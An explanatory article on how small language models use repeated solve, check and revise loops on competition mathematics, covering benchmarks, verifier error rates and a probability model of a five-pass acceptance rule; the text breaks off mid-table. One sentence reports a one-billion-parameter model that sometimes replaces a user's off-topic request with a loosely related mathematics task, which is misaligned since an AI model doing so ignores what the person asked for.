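# Self-checking and revision loops in small language models: how repeated rounds extend what a model can solve in one pass

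## The single-pass limit and the idea of checking and revising

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a short word, a piece of a longer one, a digit or a symbol). A sampling routine picks one token and adds it to the passage, and the process repeats. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the values set during training. The largest models have more than two trillion. A small model has up to about 10 billion, few enough to run on a single graphics card.

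Small models have become good at competition mathematics, but they all fail some problems in a single attempt. One remedy is to call the same model again. The first call writes a solution, the second checks it and lists the errors it finds, and the third uses that list to rewrite the solution. The surrounding program then repeats the check and the revision in a loop. The loop can help only if the later calls supply something the first one lacked, which varies from problem to problem.

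### One call to a model

Until 2024 most models answered a mathematics problem with a short derivation. OpenAI's o1 and then the openly released DeepSeek-R1 did better by writing a long chain of thought first. Such a model tries an approach, runs into a contradiction, backs up, and tests a small case before writing the solution the user sees. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The working can be very long, and *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 93,690 tokens per olympiad proof for its 4-billion-parameter model.

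A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, including its own reasoning. This limit is called its context window, and the operator often sets a lower limit on each call to save time and money. A single pass is one call in which the model reasons within these limits and then gives one solution.

Two passes over the same problem differ because the routine draws tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much they differ. Near 0 the routine almost always takes the most likely token, and at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. One different word in the opening lines can commit a pass to using coordinates instead of similar triangles, and 30,000 tokens later the two passes may end on different answers. So a model usually solves a given problem at some rate, say 3 passes in 10, rather than always or never.

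### Benchmarks and scores

Much of the evidence on loops in small models comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America sets two papers a year with 15 problems each. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark it and a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. With only 30 problems a year, each one changes a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

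The year of an exam matters because a model may have seen older problems in training. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet model, on its low reasoning setting, answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few for any working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems at the same positions in the 2026 exam. Even a new exam can contain familiar material. Huang and Yang (2025) note in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems had close analogues online before the exam.

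MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from MATH, an older collection covering seven school subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. It is much easier than AIME 2026. In the baseline runs of *LOCKS* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 94.0% on MATH500 and 59.2% on AIME 2026.

Two harder sets come from Google DeepMind and imitate the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship of school mathematics. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, IMO-AnswerBench, which has 400 olympiad problems with short answers, 100 each from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Experts altered the problems so that memory would not help. Answers can be expressions or sets as well as integers, so a language model judges whether each one matches the reference. The model agreed with human graders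 on 791 of 800 solutions.

IMO-ProofBench, from the same team, has 60 problems that require complete proofs, 30 basic and 30 advanced. Graders score each proof from 0 to 7, as at the olympiad, and give little credit for a correct final answer with a broken argument. ProofBench, by Wenjie Ma and colleagues, also scores written proofs, though it was first built to test graders. A large model with a marking scheme now produces most scores on both benchmarks, because expert marking is slow and expensive.

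Two measures are common for problems with a final answer. Single-pass accuracy is the average share of single passes that are correct (papers write Pass@1, or Avg@K for an average over K passes). Majority vote takes the most frequent final answer among many passes, even if it has less than half of the votes. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report both for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. Its single-pass accuracy was 82.8% on the 2024 problems and 74.4% on the 2025 problems, or 78.6% overall. A majority vote over 128 passes solved 51 of the 60 problems, or 85%. Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs seldom look alike and a program can't count them as the same answer.

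Those 8B figures were strong for their size in 2025. They are ordinary now, as the single-pass scores (in percent) that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, collected in June 2026 make plain:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4 billion | 79.0 | 51.6 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 7 billion | 80.2 | 60.6 |
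| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 83.1 |

Gaps of a few points in such a table mean little, because two teams can get results that far apart for the same model. Qu and colleagues measured 55.8% on IMO-AnswerBench for the Qwen model that scores 51.6% here, but their figure for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was five points lower than the other team's.

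Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues reached 94.0% on AIME 2026 with a one-billion-parameter model (*Limite 1B*, November 2026). The model is specialized for mathematics, and it sometimes replaces a request from outside the subject with a loosely related mathematical task. Large models score 97 to 99%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A score of 94% leaves fewer than two of the thirty problems unsolved on average, so the current AIME has almost no room to show gains from a revision loop in the best small models. Olympiad proofs leave much more room, since QED-Nano, which was built for them, scores 40% on IMO-ProofBench in a single pass. The AIME results from 2025 are still useful for understanding how loops behave, but they are out of date on what small models can solve.

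### Three ways to fail

A problem lies beyond a model's single-pass limit when neither one pass nor a vote over many independent passes gives the correct answer. This limit depends on the token ceiling and on how many passes someone is willing to run.

Sometimes the model runs out of tokens. Suppose the limit is 64,000 and the only solution the model finds takes about 90,000. Then every pass breaks off before reaching an answer, no matter how many are run. The marking rule in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) counts all of these passes as wrong. Huang and Yang ran into the token limit with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on olympiad problems, where the first call almost always used all 32,768 of its thinking tokens. A second call that starts from the unfinished draft gets a new allowance, which is the simplest reason to expect a loop to help.

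But a pass that reaches the token limit was not necessarily heading toward a solution. At one stage of training, Qu and colleagues' model had learned to imitate proofs of at most 45,000 tokens, yet it often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly when its proof was wrong. It repeated itself or meandered until the context window was full, and would have kept doing so in a larger one.

In other cases passes finish, but too few of them reach the correct answer. If a model is right in 1% of passes, the chance that 64 passes contain at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, a little under half. Even then, the correct answer typically gets only one vote and wins only if nearly all the other answers differ from one another. Of the nine problems that the 8B model of Liu and colleagues missed by vote, two had a single-pass success rate of zero and two had a rate of about 0.6%. (The team gives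 the sample as 128 passes, but one success in 128 would be 0.8%. All nine rates fit a sample of 160.) Zero successes in a sample of that size do not prove that the model can never find the answer, since a true rate of 2% would occasionally give the same result. For the loop to help more than extra passes on such a problem, revising a wrong draft with a list of its errors must work better than starting over.

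The third kind of failure is a wrong answer that comes up more often than the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is 204 and the model reaches it in 30% of passes, but a common mistake leads to 216 in 40%. A vote over 100 passes is then right only about 10% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 almost never. If the wrong answers were instead spread over many numbers, 204 would easily win the vote with the same 30%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, explains the case of scattered wrong answers well, but it also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, which is true only when the correct answer is the most frequent one. One of the nine AIME problems, about the side length of a hexagon, had a single-pass rate of 18% and still lost the vote, so at least one wrong answer must have been more common.

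Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with a single pass, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. These shares overstate the harm, because a question that drops from 5% to zero counts as much as one that drops from 45%. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because of large gains on a minority of questions. Neither model was a long-reasoning model. The questions were also multiple choice, so wrong answers were spread over few options, and voting should work better on the AIME in that respect.

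Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept the models' parameters fixed and switched only their reasoning mode on or off, over five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. The overall harm was modest, since reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change anything. On the remaining problems, however, agreement between passes is weaker evidence of correctness than it is without reasoning. A loop would need a check that rejects the common wrong answer on these problems, but the same model that keeps producing that answer also does the checking.

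The categories can overlap. If the correct route is long and a likely mistake is short, a low token limit cuts off the correct passes and lets the wrong ones finish, so a vote picks the mistake. Raising the limit might fix what looked like a persistent error.

### Where the loop came from

The usual starting point is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a program asks a model for a draft, passes the draft back to the same model for feedback, and then asks for a new draft, supplying all earlier drafts and feedback. It stops after four iterations, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal. The team tested this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without extra training. On dialogue writing, GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. Scores on grade-school mathematics barely changed, with GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%, ChatGPT going from 74.8% to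 75.0% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. The feedback was the weak part. In 94% of the mathematics cases, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good", which gave the model nothing to work on when revising. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points.

Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that accuracy fell when models revised their reasoning without outside feedback. Interest in loops returned with the IMO of July 2025, when Huang and Yang used a check-and-revise pipeline to solve five of the six problems with each of three leading proprietary models. By then the models reasoned at length and checked their work much more thoroughly. A few months later, Liu and colleagues objected that such pipelines depend on an ability to check and correct that small open models mostly lack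 on hard problems, though they still ran a loop on their own 8B model.

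## How the solve, check and revise loop works

A language model retains nothing between calls, so each prompt must include whatever the model needs from earlier calls. The program around the model, called the scaffold, stores the drafts, adds that text to each prompt and decides when to stop. Loops differ mainly in what text each call receives and what the scaffold does with the reply.

A round is one check and the revision that follows it. A run is one first solution and all the rounds that follow, and a scaffold can start many runs on the same problem. Huang and Yang's pipeline for IMO 2025 has long prompts and a strict exit rule, which determines when the scaffold accepts or abandons a solution. Liu and colleagues removed most of this from their loop, which they designed for an 8B model.

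### A pipeline with an exit rule

In the pseudocode below, `model(...)` is one call and the items in brackets are the text it receives.

```
draft = model(solver prompt, problem)
draft = model(solver prompt, problem, draft, "review and improve")
passes = 0, failures = 0
loop:
    report = model(grader prompt, problem, draft)
    if the report passes the draft:
        passes = passes + 1, failures = 0
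        if passes = 5: accept the draft and stop
    else:
        failures = failures + 1, passes = 0
        if failures = 10: give up and stop
        report = model(review prompt, problem, draft, report)   (optional)
        draft = model(solver prompt, problem, draft, report)
```

Under the solver prompt, a correct final answer that rests on flawed reasoning counts as a failure. A model that can't finish must not guess, and should present only the partial results it can prove, such as a key lemma or one complete case of a proof by cases. The reply must begin with a summary that gives a verdict (complete or partial) and a sketch of the method, followed by the full proof with no abandoned attempts. Huang and Yang read a random selection of these first drafts and judged their overall quality low.

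The second call prompts the model to review and improve its own draft. Nothing has been checked yet, so the model has no list of errors to work from. This step mainly gives it more tokens to think with.

For the check, the scaffold uses a different prompt to make the model act as a strict olympiad grader. The model must go through the proof step by step, report every issue without fixing any, and classify each as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the logical chain. The prompt's example is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete, such as swapping a limit and an integral without showing that the swap is valid.

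The category also determines how the check continues. After a critical error, the model skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts, such as another case of the same proof. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues checking. The bug report can therefore list problems that come after the first one, and it quotes the faulty passage for each.

A gap can be hard to tell from a concise argument. Huang and Yang distinguish major gaps, which can invalidate a proof, from minor ones that a mathematician might not count at all, but the grader prompt puts both in one category. They found that the check sometimes reported gaps in nearly trivial steps. The pipeline has two defenses against false alarms, where the check declares a correct solution wrong. In the optional review, another model call deletes issues that aren't real from the bug report. In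 the revision, the model can disagree with an item and rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding instead of changing the mathematics. Huang and Yang compare this to an author who answers a mistaken referee by writing more clearly.

The scaffold checks a passing draft again without changing it and accepts it after five passes in a row. Huang and Yang say the pipeline gives up on a solution if serious errors keep turning up, but they don't give a number. Liu and colleagues, who applied the same procedure to their own model, stop after ten failed checks in a row, and any pass resets that count to zero.

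The five passes guard against a false pass, a check that declares a wrong solution correct. Suppose a check misses the error in a certain wrong proof half the time. If the checks were independent, all five would miss it only about 3% of the time. Requiring five passes also leads to unnecessary revisions of correct proofs. If one check in ten raises a false alarm, a correct proof passes its first five checks 59% of the time and is otherwise sent for revision. But five calls to the same model aren't independent, especially at the temperature of 0.1 that Huang and Yang set where they could, and a mistake that the model regularly misses can pass all five.

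An accepted solution takes at least seven calls, two to write it and five to check it. A run that fails its first ten checks takes 21 calls, not counting the optional reviews. Many runs end without a solution, so the scaffold starts several independent runs. *IMO 2025 Problem Solver*, Yang and Huang's (2025) guide to their published code, gives a default of 10 parallel runs and recommends 10 to 20 for harder problems. A program searches the logs for a fixed phrase that marks an accepted solution, so success at this stage means only that the model approved its own proof five times.

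### Results on olympiad problems

Huang and Yang solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5. All three models are large, so the result can't show what a small model would do. The team turned off web search and code, and published the full proofs as evidence.

The baselines come from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the most promising one for human graders to mark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The pipeline's five out of six is much higher, but the scores don't measure quite the same thing. Grok-4's 21.4% and GPT-5's 38.1% equal 9 and 16 of the olympiad's 42 points, so the baselines apparently include partial credit, whereas the pipeline's score counts solved problems. Huang and Yang report that score as 85.7%, though five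 out of six is 83.3%. The amounts of computation also differ, since the pipeline could use many runs of many calls each.

In the first experiments, Gemini received hints to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Later runs solved both without hints but used more computation. None of the three models solved Problem 6, which is about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini answered 4048, which is an easy upper bound. Its argument that no smaller number works assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile that spans several rows can be on the left in one row and on the right in another.

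Other teams have since run the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, MathArena measured 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it. Those scores would have placed third and 92nd among 434 human participants. The competition took place after the code was released, so its developers couldn't have tuned it to these problems.

The gain was much smaller when Luong and colleagues tested the pipeline on IMO-ProofBench, although they allowed up to 30 rounds per run and 100 runs in parallel. Human experts graded the proofs, and the scores are percentages of the available points:

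| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (30) | 55.2 | 69.5 |
| Advanced (30) | 17.6 | 24.8 |
| – newly written (18) | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| – altered from IMO 2024 (6) | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| – from USAMO 2025 (6) | 33.3 | 52.4 |

On the advanced problems, the pipeline scored 52 out of 210 points and the model alone scored 37. Of the 15 extra points, 13 came from the 12 competition problems and only 2 from the 18 new ones. This could mean the pipeline works best when the model is already somewhat familiar with the material. It could also be chance, because one complete proof is worth seven points.

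### A loop without an exit rule

Besides checking hard problems poorly, small open models don't follow instructions reliably, as Liu and colleagues observed. Under an exit rule, both weaknesses can end a run too soon. Ten false or unhelpful rejections make the scaffold give up, and five false passes make it accept a wrong answer. The team found the first of these the more serious. Its own loop has no such rule:

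```
draft = model(problem)
repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    report = model(problem, draft, check prompt)
    draft  = model(problem, draft, check prompt, report, revision prompt)
return draft
```

The two prompts total fewer than 80 words. The first asks the model to check the solution step by step, write a short report with the key points and any errors, and end with a 1 for correct or a 0 for incorrect. The second asks it to "reconsider the problem carefully and provide a corrected solution". Neither defines kinds of errors or describes the layout of a proof. The AIME needs only a final answer, so the prompts can specify less.

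The revision call receives the verdict, a 1 or a 0, as part of the report, and the scaffold runs the revision either way. A false pass therefore can't end the run, and the model can still find the error in the next round. However, a correct draft with a correct verdict also goes to revision, under a prompt that asks for a corrected solution, and the model may spoil it. Whether the loop helps depends on how often revision repairs a wrong draft and how often it spoils a correct one.

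A run of 80 rounds takes 161 calls. The checks don't mark any draft as final, so the team did many runs and took a majority vote over the answers from the last ten rounds of each. This solved five of the nine AIME problems that the team's 8B model had failed to solve by voting, while the same model solved two of them with Huang and Yang's exit rule.

### A new token budget on each call

Besides helping a model find errors, a loop gives it more tokens to work with, because each call has its own limit. Huang and Yang note that a model may spend a few thousand tokens proving even a trivial fact. At 3,000 tokens each, Gemini's limit of 32,768 covers about ten such facts. A typical IMO problem needs more, so the first call almost always reached the limit.

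The self-improvement step gives the model another 32,768 thinking tokens to improve its first draft before any check. Huang and Yang report that the drafts were consistently and noticeably better afterwards, though they give no measurement. An accepted solution takes at least seven calls, and seven calls have a combined limit of about 229,000 thinking tokens.

Independent attempts also get a new budget each, but every one starts from nothing, whereas the second call in a loop can begin with a lemma that the first one proved. This works only if the lemma is in the draft, so the solver prompt's rule about partial results has a practical use. If the model states two proved lemmas and marks the rest as missing, the next call can build on them, but if it presents an incomplete proof as complete, the next call has a false claim to sort out. A model that breaks off in the middle of its chain of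 thought may not have written any solution, in which case the next call is no better off than a fresh attempt.

### What the next call does not receive

The draft passed from call to call is the solution the model writes after thinking, usually about a page, without the chain of thought. Chat interfaces for reasoning models normally work this way. DeepSeek's developer documentation page *Thinking Mode* explains that the interface ignores reasoning from earlier turns, even if a program sends it back, unless the model used an external tool along the way. Qwen's *核心概念* ("core concepts") gives much the same rule for Alibaba's models. Only the final turn should contain a thinking block, except in multi-step tool use.

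The main reason not to pass the full reasoning from one call to the next is its length. A message from Qwen3 in thinking mode can run to 38,912 tokens, so three of them would nearly fill a context window of 131,072. The 161 calls of an 80-round run, at up to 64,000 tokens each, could produce about 10 million. Passing on the reasoning is feasible when it is short. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes loops that pass on the full previous chain of thought with a limit of 16,000 tokens per call, though the paper's own method passes on a summary.

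The information lost between calls is mostly work in progress, such as approaches that failed and why, small cases the model computed, and doubts about a particular step. The next call has to redo any of this work it needs. Leaving it out may also help, since a model that reads its old chain of thought could follow it to the same mistake.

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in a related setting. They trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to pause at intervals during one long pass, summarize the latest block of reasoning and continue from the summaries. To make the training data, a large OpenAI model compressed blocks of about 1,150 tokens into summaries of about 194. Its first attempts often left out formulas or intermediate values that later steps needed, and only 28% met the team's quality threshold. Up to two rounds of feedback from a second model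 call raised that share to 92%. After this training, the 8B model still scored 6.3 points lower on average than it did with its full reasoning in view, and the 32B model scored 3.5 points lower.

A model stores internal values for each token it reads or writes. Those models kept the values for their summaries, which still carried information from the reasoning visible when the summaries were written. A loop discards these values and restarts from text alone. When the team recomputed the values from only the summary text, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by 15 points. This drop is not an estimate for revision loops, because these models had learned to rely on the stored values. But their summaries were only about six times shorter than the reasoning, whereas a loop may replace 60,000 tokens of reasoning with a single page.

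In the loop of Liu and colleagues, each check receives only the problem and the current solution, and each revision also receives the latest report. Self-Refine, by contrast, supplied all previous drafts and feedback. Without older drafts, the model can repeat a mistake it has already corrected, as it did in an 80-round run from which the team published excerpts. The problem, from AIME 2025, asks for the smallest possible sum of distances from a point to the five corners of a given pentagon. One draft places the point at the middle of a diagonal, where the sum is 38 + 21√3, or about 74.4, and answers 62. The check rejects this, and the revision arrives at 38 + 19√3, about 70.9, and the correct answer, 60. Another excerpt from the same run begins with the same midpoint and the same 62, and the model has to refute it again before returning to 60.

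Both checks reached the right verdict, but each made a mistake. The first gives the sum of distances at the point (10, 10) as about 70.07, which is impossible because it is below the true minimum. The actual value is about 71.8, still small enough to rule out 74.4 as the minimum. The second finds the minimum numerically as 70.913 and then states that no number of the required form equals it, although 38 + 19√3 differs from it by only about 0.004. The revisions still reached 60. One of them describes its minimum as unattainable in this pentagon and then gives it as the answer, which the AIME would mark as correct.

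A scaffold can keep a short record to prevent such repeats. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026), each new attempt receives a summary of the previous solution and a list of past answers judged wrong, with an explanation of each error. If 62 had been on the list, the model would at least have had a reason to distrust the midpoint. But no outside source confirms that the listed answers are wrong. If the model abandons a correct answer, that answer can end up on the list with a plausible argument against it. The only protection is the prompt's advice to take the information "with a grain of salt".

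## How well a small model can check its own work

A check can pass a wrong solution (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false alarm). Both cause problems even in a loop without an exit rule. After a false pass, the revision call has to find the mistake without help because the report lists no errors, while after a false alarm it receives a list of errors that the solution doesn't contain.

Researchers don't agree on names for these errors. Some call a false pass a false positive and others call it a false negative, depending on whether "positive" means a correct solution or a detected error.

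### The 2023 evidence against self-correction

Huang and colleagues gave each model three calls. It answered the question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in the prompt. A second round added two more calls. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy (in percent) fell for all four models:

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
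|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 was tested on all 1,319 problems and the other models on a random 200, so GPT-4's final loss is 13 problems and GPT-4-Turbo's is only three. Llama-2's drop is far too large to be chance, though its size depended on the wording of the review prompt. When prompted to verify the answer and explain the verdict, Llama-2 scored 58.0% after one round and 41.5% after two.

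Huang and colleagues also ran the loop on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with an answer key, stopping revision as soon as the answer was right. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 97.5% for GPT-4, so the models could fix some wrong answers. Without the key, they also changed correct ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, but when it switched, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one more often than it fixed a wrong one. The researchers concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

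In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*, Tyen and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors separately from fixing them. They showed models step-by-step solutions to tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, and asked for the first wrong step. Even the best models of the time struggled to find it. When the researchers supplied the location and the model redid the solution from that step, accuracy rose on all five tasks. If the same held for olympiad problems, the weak part of a revision loop would be finding the errors.

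### How often small models misjudge a solution

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* reports both kinds of error, accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones, for two models built on Llama 3.1 that judged their own first solutions.

| Benchmark | False passes, 8 billion | False alarms, 8 billion | False passes, 70 billion | False alarms, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
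| MATH500 | 70 of 205 | 29 of 295 | 100 of 115 | 0 of 385 |
| AMC 2023 | 7 of 29 | 2 of 11 | 16 of 19 | 0 of 21 |
| AIME 2024 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 1 | 19 of 23 | 1 of 7 |

In figures from *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), the 8B and 70B models were both about 80% accurate at checking their own solutions on MATH500. But the 70B model approved nearly everything, so its checking helped little. Of all its solutions, 77% were correct, compared with 79% of those it approved. Checking helped the 8B model more, with 59% of all its solutions correct and 79% of those it approved. On the AIME, the 8B model rejected all 30 of its solutions, including the only correct one, so its accuracy as a checker was 97% even though it did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

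Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a check will help a revision loop. Balanced accuracy is a fairer single measure. It averages the share of correct solutions that a checker accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 50%.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as checkers on 2,347 mathematics problems. Every model attempted each problem 64 times, and the average success rate defined the problem's difficulty. Each model then judged a sample of solutions from all the models. A revision loop would be most useful on problems that the models solved in 10 to 30% of attempts, but there balanced accuracy levelled off near 65%, and better problem-solvers were hardly any better at checking.

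Problem difficulty mainly affected false alarms. Checkers tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the solution, and on hard problems their own answer is often wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of false alarms contained such a mistake. False passes showed no consistent trend with difficulty but depended on which model had written the solution. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors in solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes, whereas a strong solver may miss a case early and then reason consistently from there.

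Very small models do worse still. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen2.5 models judge solutions by a 7B reasoning model. The 1.5B model was right 45.6% of the time, the 3B model 59.8% and the 7B model 64.5%. After reinforcement learning on solving problems, they scored 46.0%, 55.2% and 68.8%, so better solving did not reliably improve checking. Training on the checking task improved all three. The team also added the untrained 1.5B model's verdicts on its own answers to a majority vote. Accuracy barely changed on three benchmarks and fell from 14.3% to 10.7% on the fourth.

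Some checkers lean towards rejection. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a 7B model, built to score mathematical solutions, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong solutions were artificial corruptions, which are probably easier to spot than a strong model's own errors.

Smaller models check written proofs less accurately than larger ones almost entirely because they pass more flawed proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. On average, the open models' false-pass rate was 13.3 points higher than that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the two groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. In one typical failure, the checker repeated the proof's invalid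 step word for word and approved it. In another, it made up a missing argument and gave the proof credit for it.

The smaller models could find most of the errors when the prompts varied enough. The team wrote 12 prompts, including one that told the model to look for small counterexamples to every stated lemma and another that told it to try repairing the proof and reject it if it needed repairs. With these prompts, GPT-OSS-20B flagged 137 of 140 wrong proofs at least once, and about 85% of the errors it found matched the ones a larger model had marked. But strict prompts also make models reject good proofs, up to 37.3% of them in tests on the 120B version.

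### Checking one's own solutions

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks. Models judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of unrelated models. For each pairing, the team measured the gain from resampling until the checker accepts an answer, which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. The gain was largest between unrelated models and smallest when a model checked itself. The better a model was at solving, the more often it accepted its own wrong solutions.

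Training on long reasoning made models worse at checking their own work. In both Qwen families that the team tested before and after post-training, solving improved, by 35.4 points for Qwen3, but false passes on the models' own work increased and the gain from checking fell. This is probably because such models already check during the first pass. Phrases like "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's distilled models, against 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything. Still, the errors that remain after a long pass are mostly ones the model's own checking missed, so another call to the same model is unlikely to find them.

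Since 2023, reasoning models have become better at judging their own work, but they also have fewer errors left to find. Older models wrote short derivations and could have gained from any second look, but they couldn't judge what they had written.

The advantage of an outside checker may be smaller than the comparison suggests. Lu and colleagues averaged over all unrelated solvers, so a strong model often judged the work of weaker ones, whose errors Zhou and colleagues found easier to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests large models on recent competition problems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the fewest errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's. Some of what looks like a model's bias towards its own work is therefore due to subtle errors in that work. Bias probably still plays a part, because Lu and colleagues found that false passes rose with the similarity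 between the solver's and the checker's solutions, even among unrelated models.

A second model seems clearly useful for choosing among finished answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), using one model's scores to choose among candidates gave almost no improvement, or a loss, on every benchmark. Choosing by agreement with other models beat a single-model vote over 12 samples by 20 percentage points on AIME 2024, though that is a difference of six answers on a 30-problem test.

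Hiding the solver's reasoning might help a checker, but researchers have yet to isolate the effect on competition mathematics. Loops usually hide most of the reasoning already, since the checker sees the written solution but not the chain of thought behind it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which is not about mathematics, restricting what a reviewer saw slightly reduced one kind of false alarm, from 13% to 10% of the total for a lightweight reviewer. The repeated steps that Naik and colleagues observed suggest that even reading the finished proof can lead a checker into the same mistake. Solving the problem again from scratch avoids this, but it doesn't help on problems where fresh attempts fail.

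### The five-pass rule as a race

Liu and colleagues modelled what happens when a scaffold accepts a draft after five passes in a row. Suppose a wrong draft passes one check with probability α, and a revision after a failed check repairs it with probability r. Assume for now that the checks are independent, that they raise no false alarms, and that the run can continue for as long as it needs. A wrong draft passes all five checks with probability α⁵, and the run ends wrong. Otherwise some check fails and the model revises, which gives a correct solution with probability r and another wrong draft the rest of the time. The run is a race between accepting a wrong draft and repairing it, and it ends correct with probability

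(1 − α⁵)r / (α⁵ + (1 − α⁵)r).

Suppose a model accepts a draft only after it passes five checks in a row, and otherwise revises it and starts checking again. With a false-pass rate of 0.8, a wrong draft passes all five checks about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each revision repairs a wrong draft only 5% of the time, a run that starts with a wrong draft ends correct in about 9% of cases. With a false-pass rate of 0.4, a wrong draft passes all five checks only 1% of the time, and the run ends correct in about 83% of cases. Halving the false-pass rate makes a wrong draft 32 times less likely to pass all five checks, so modest improvements in the check matter a great deal.

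Liu and colleagues prove in their appendix that if the false-pass rate α and the repair rate r satisfy α⁵ ≥ r, a run that starts from a wrong draft ends correct at most half the time, however well the check recognizes correct solutions. With a repair rate of 5%, this condition holds for every false-pass rate of about 0.55 or higher. At a false-pass rate of 0.8, revision would have to succeed almost half the time for the run to have even odds of ending correct.

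The 83% is an upper bound because it leaves out false alarms. Suppose the check rejects 30% of correct solutions, and revising a wrongly rejected solution makes it wrong half the time. Including these terms in the formula lowers the result to 58%.

Liu and colleagues left the limit of ten failed checks out of this proof because it makes the general problem intractable. For particular numbers it is easy to compute. With a repair rate of 5% and no false alarms, runs that start from a wrong draft end like this:

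| False-pass rate | Ends correct, no failure limit | Ends correct, limit of ten | Ends wrong, limit of ten | Abandoned, limit of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9% | 9% | 91% | 0% |
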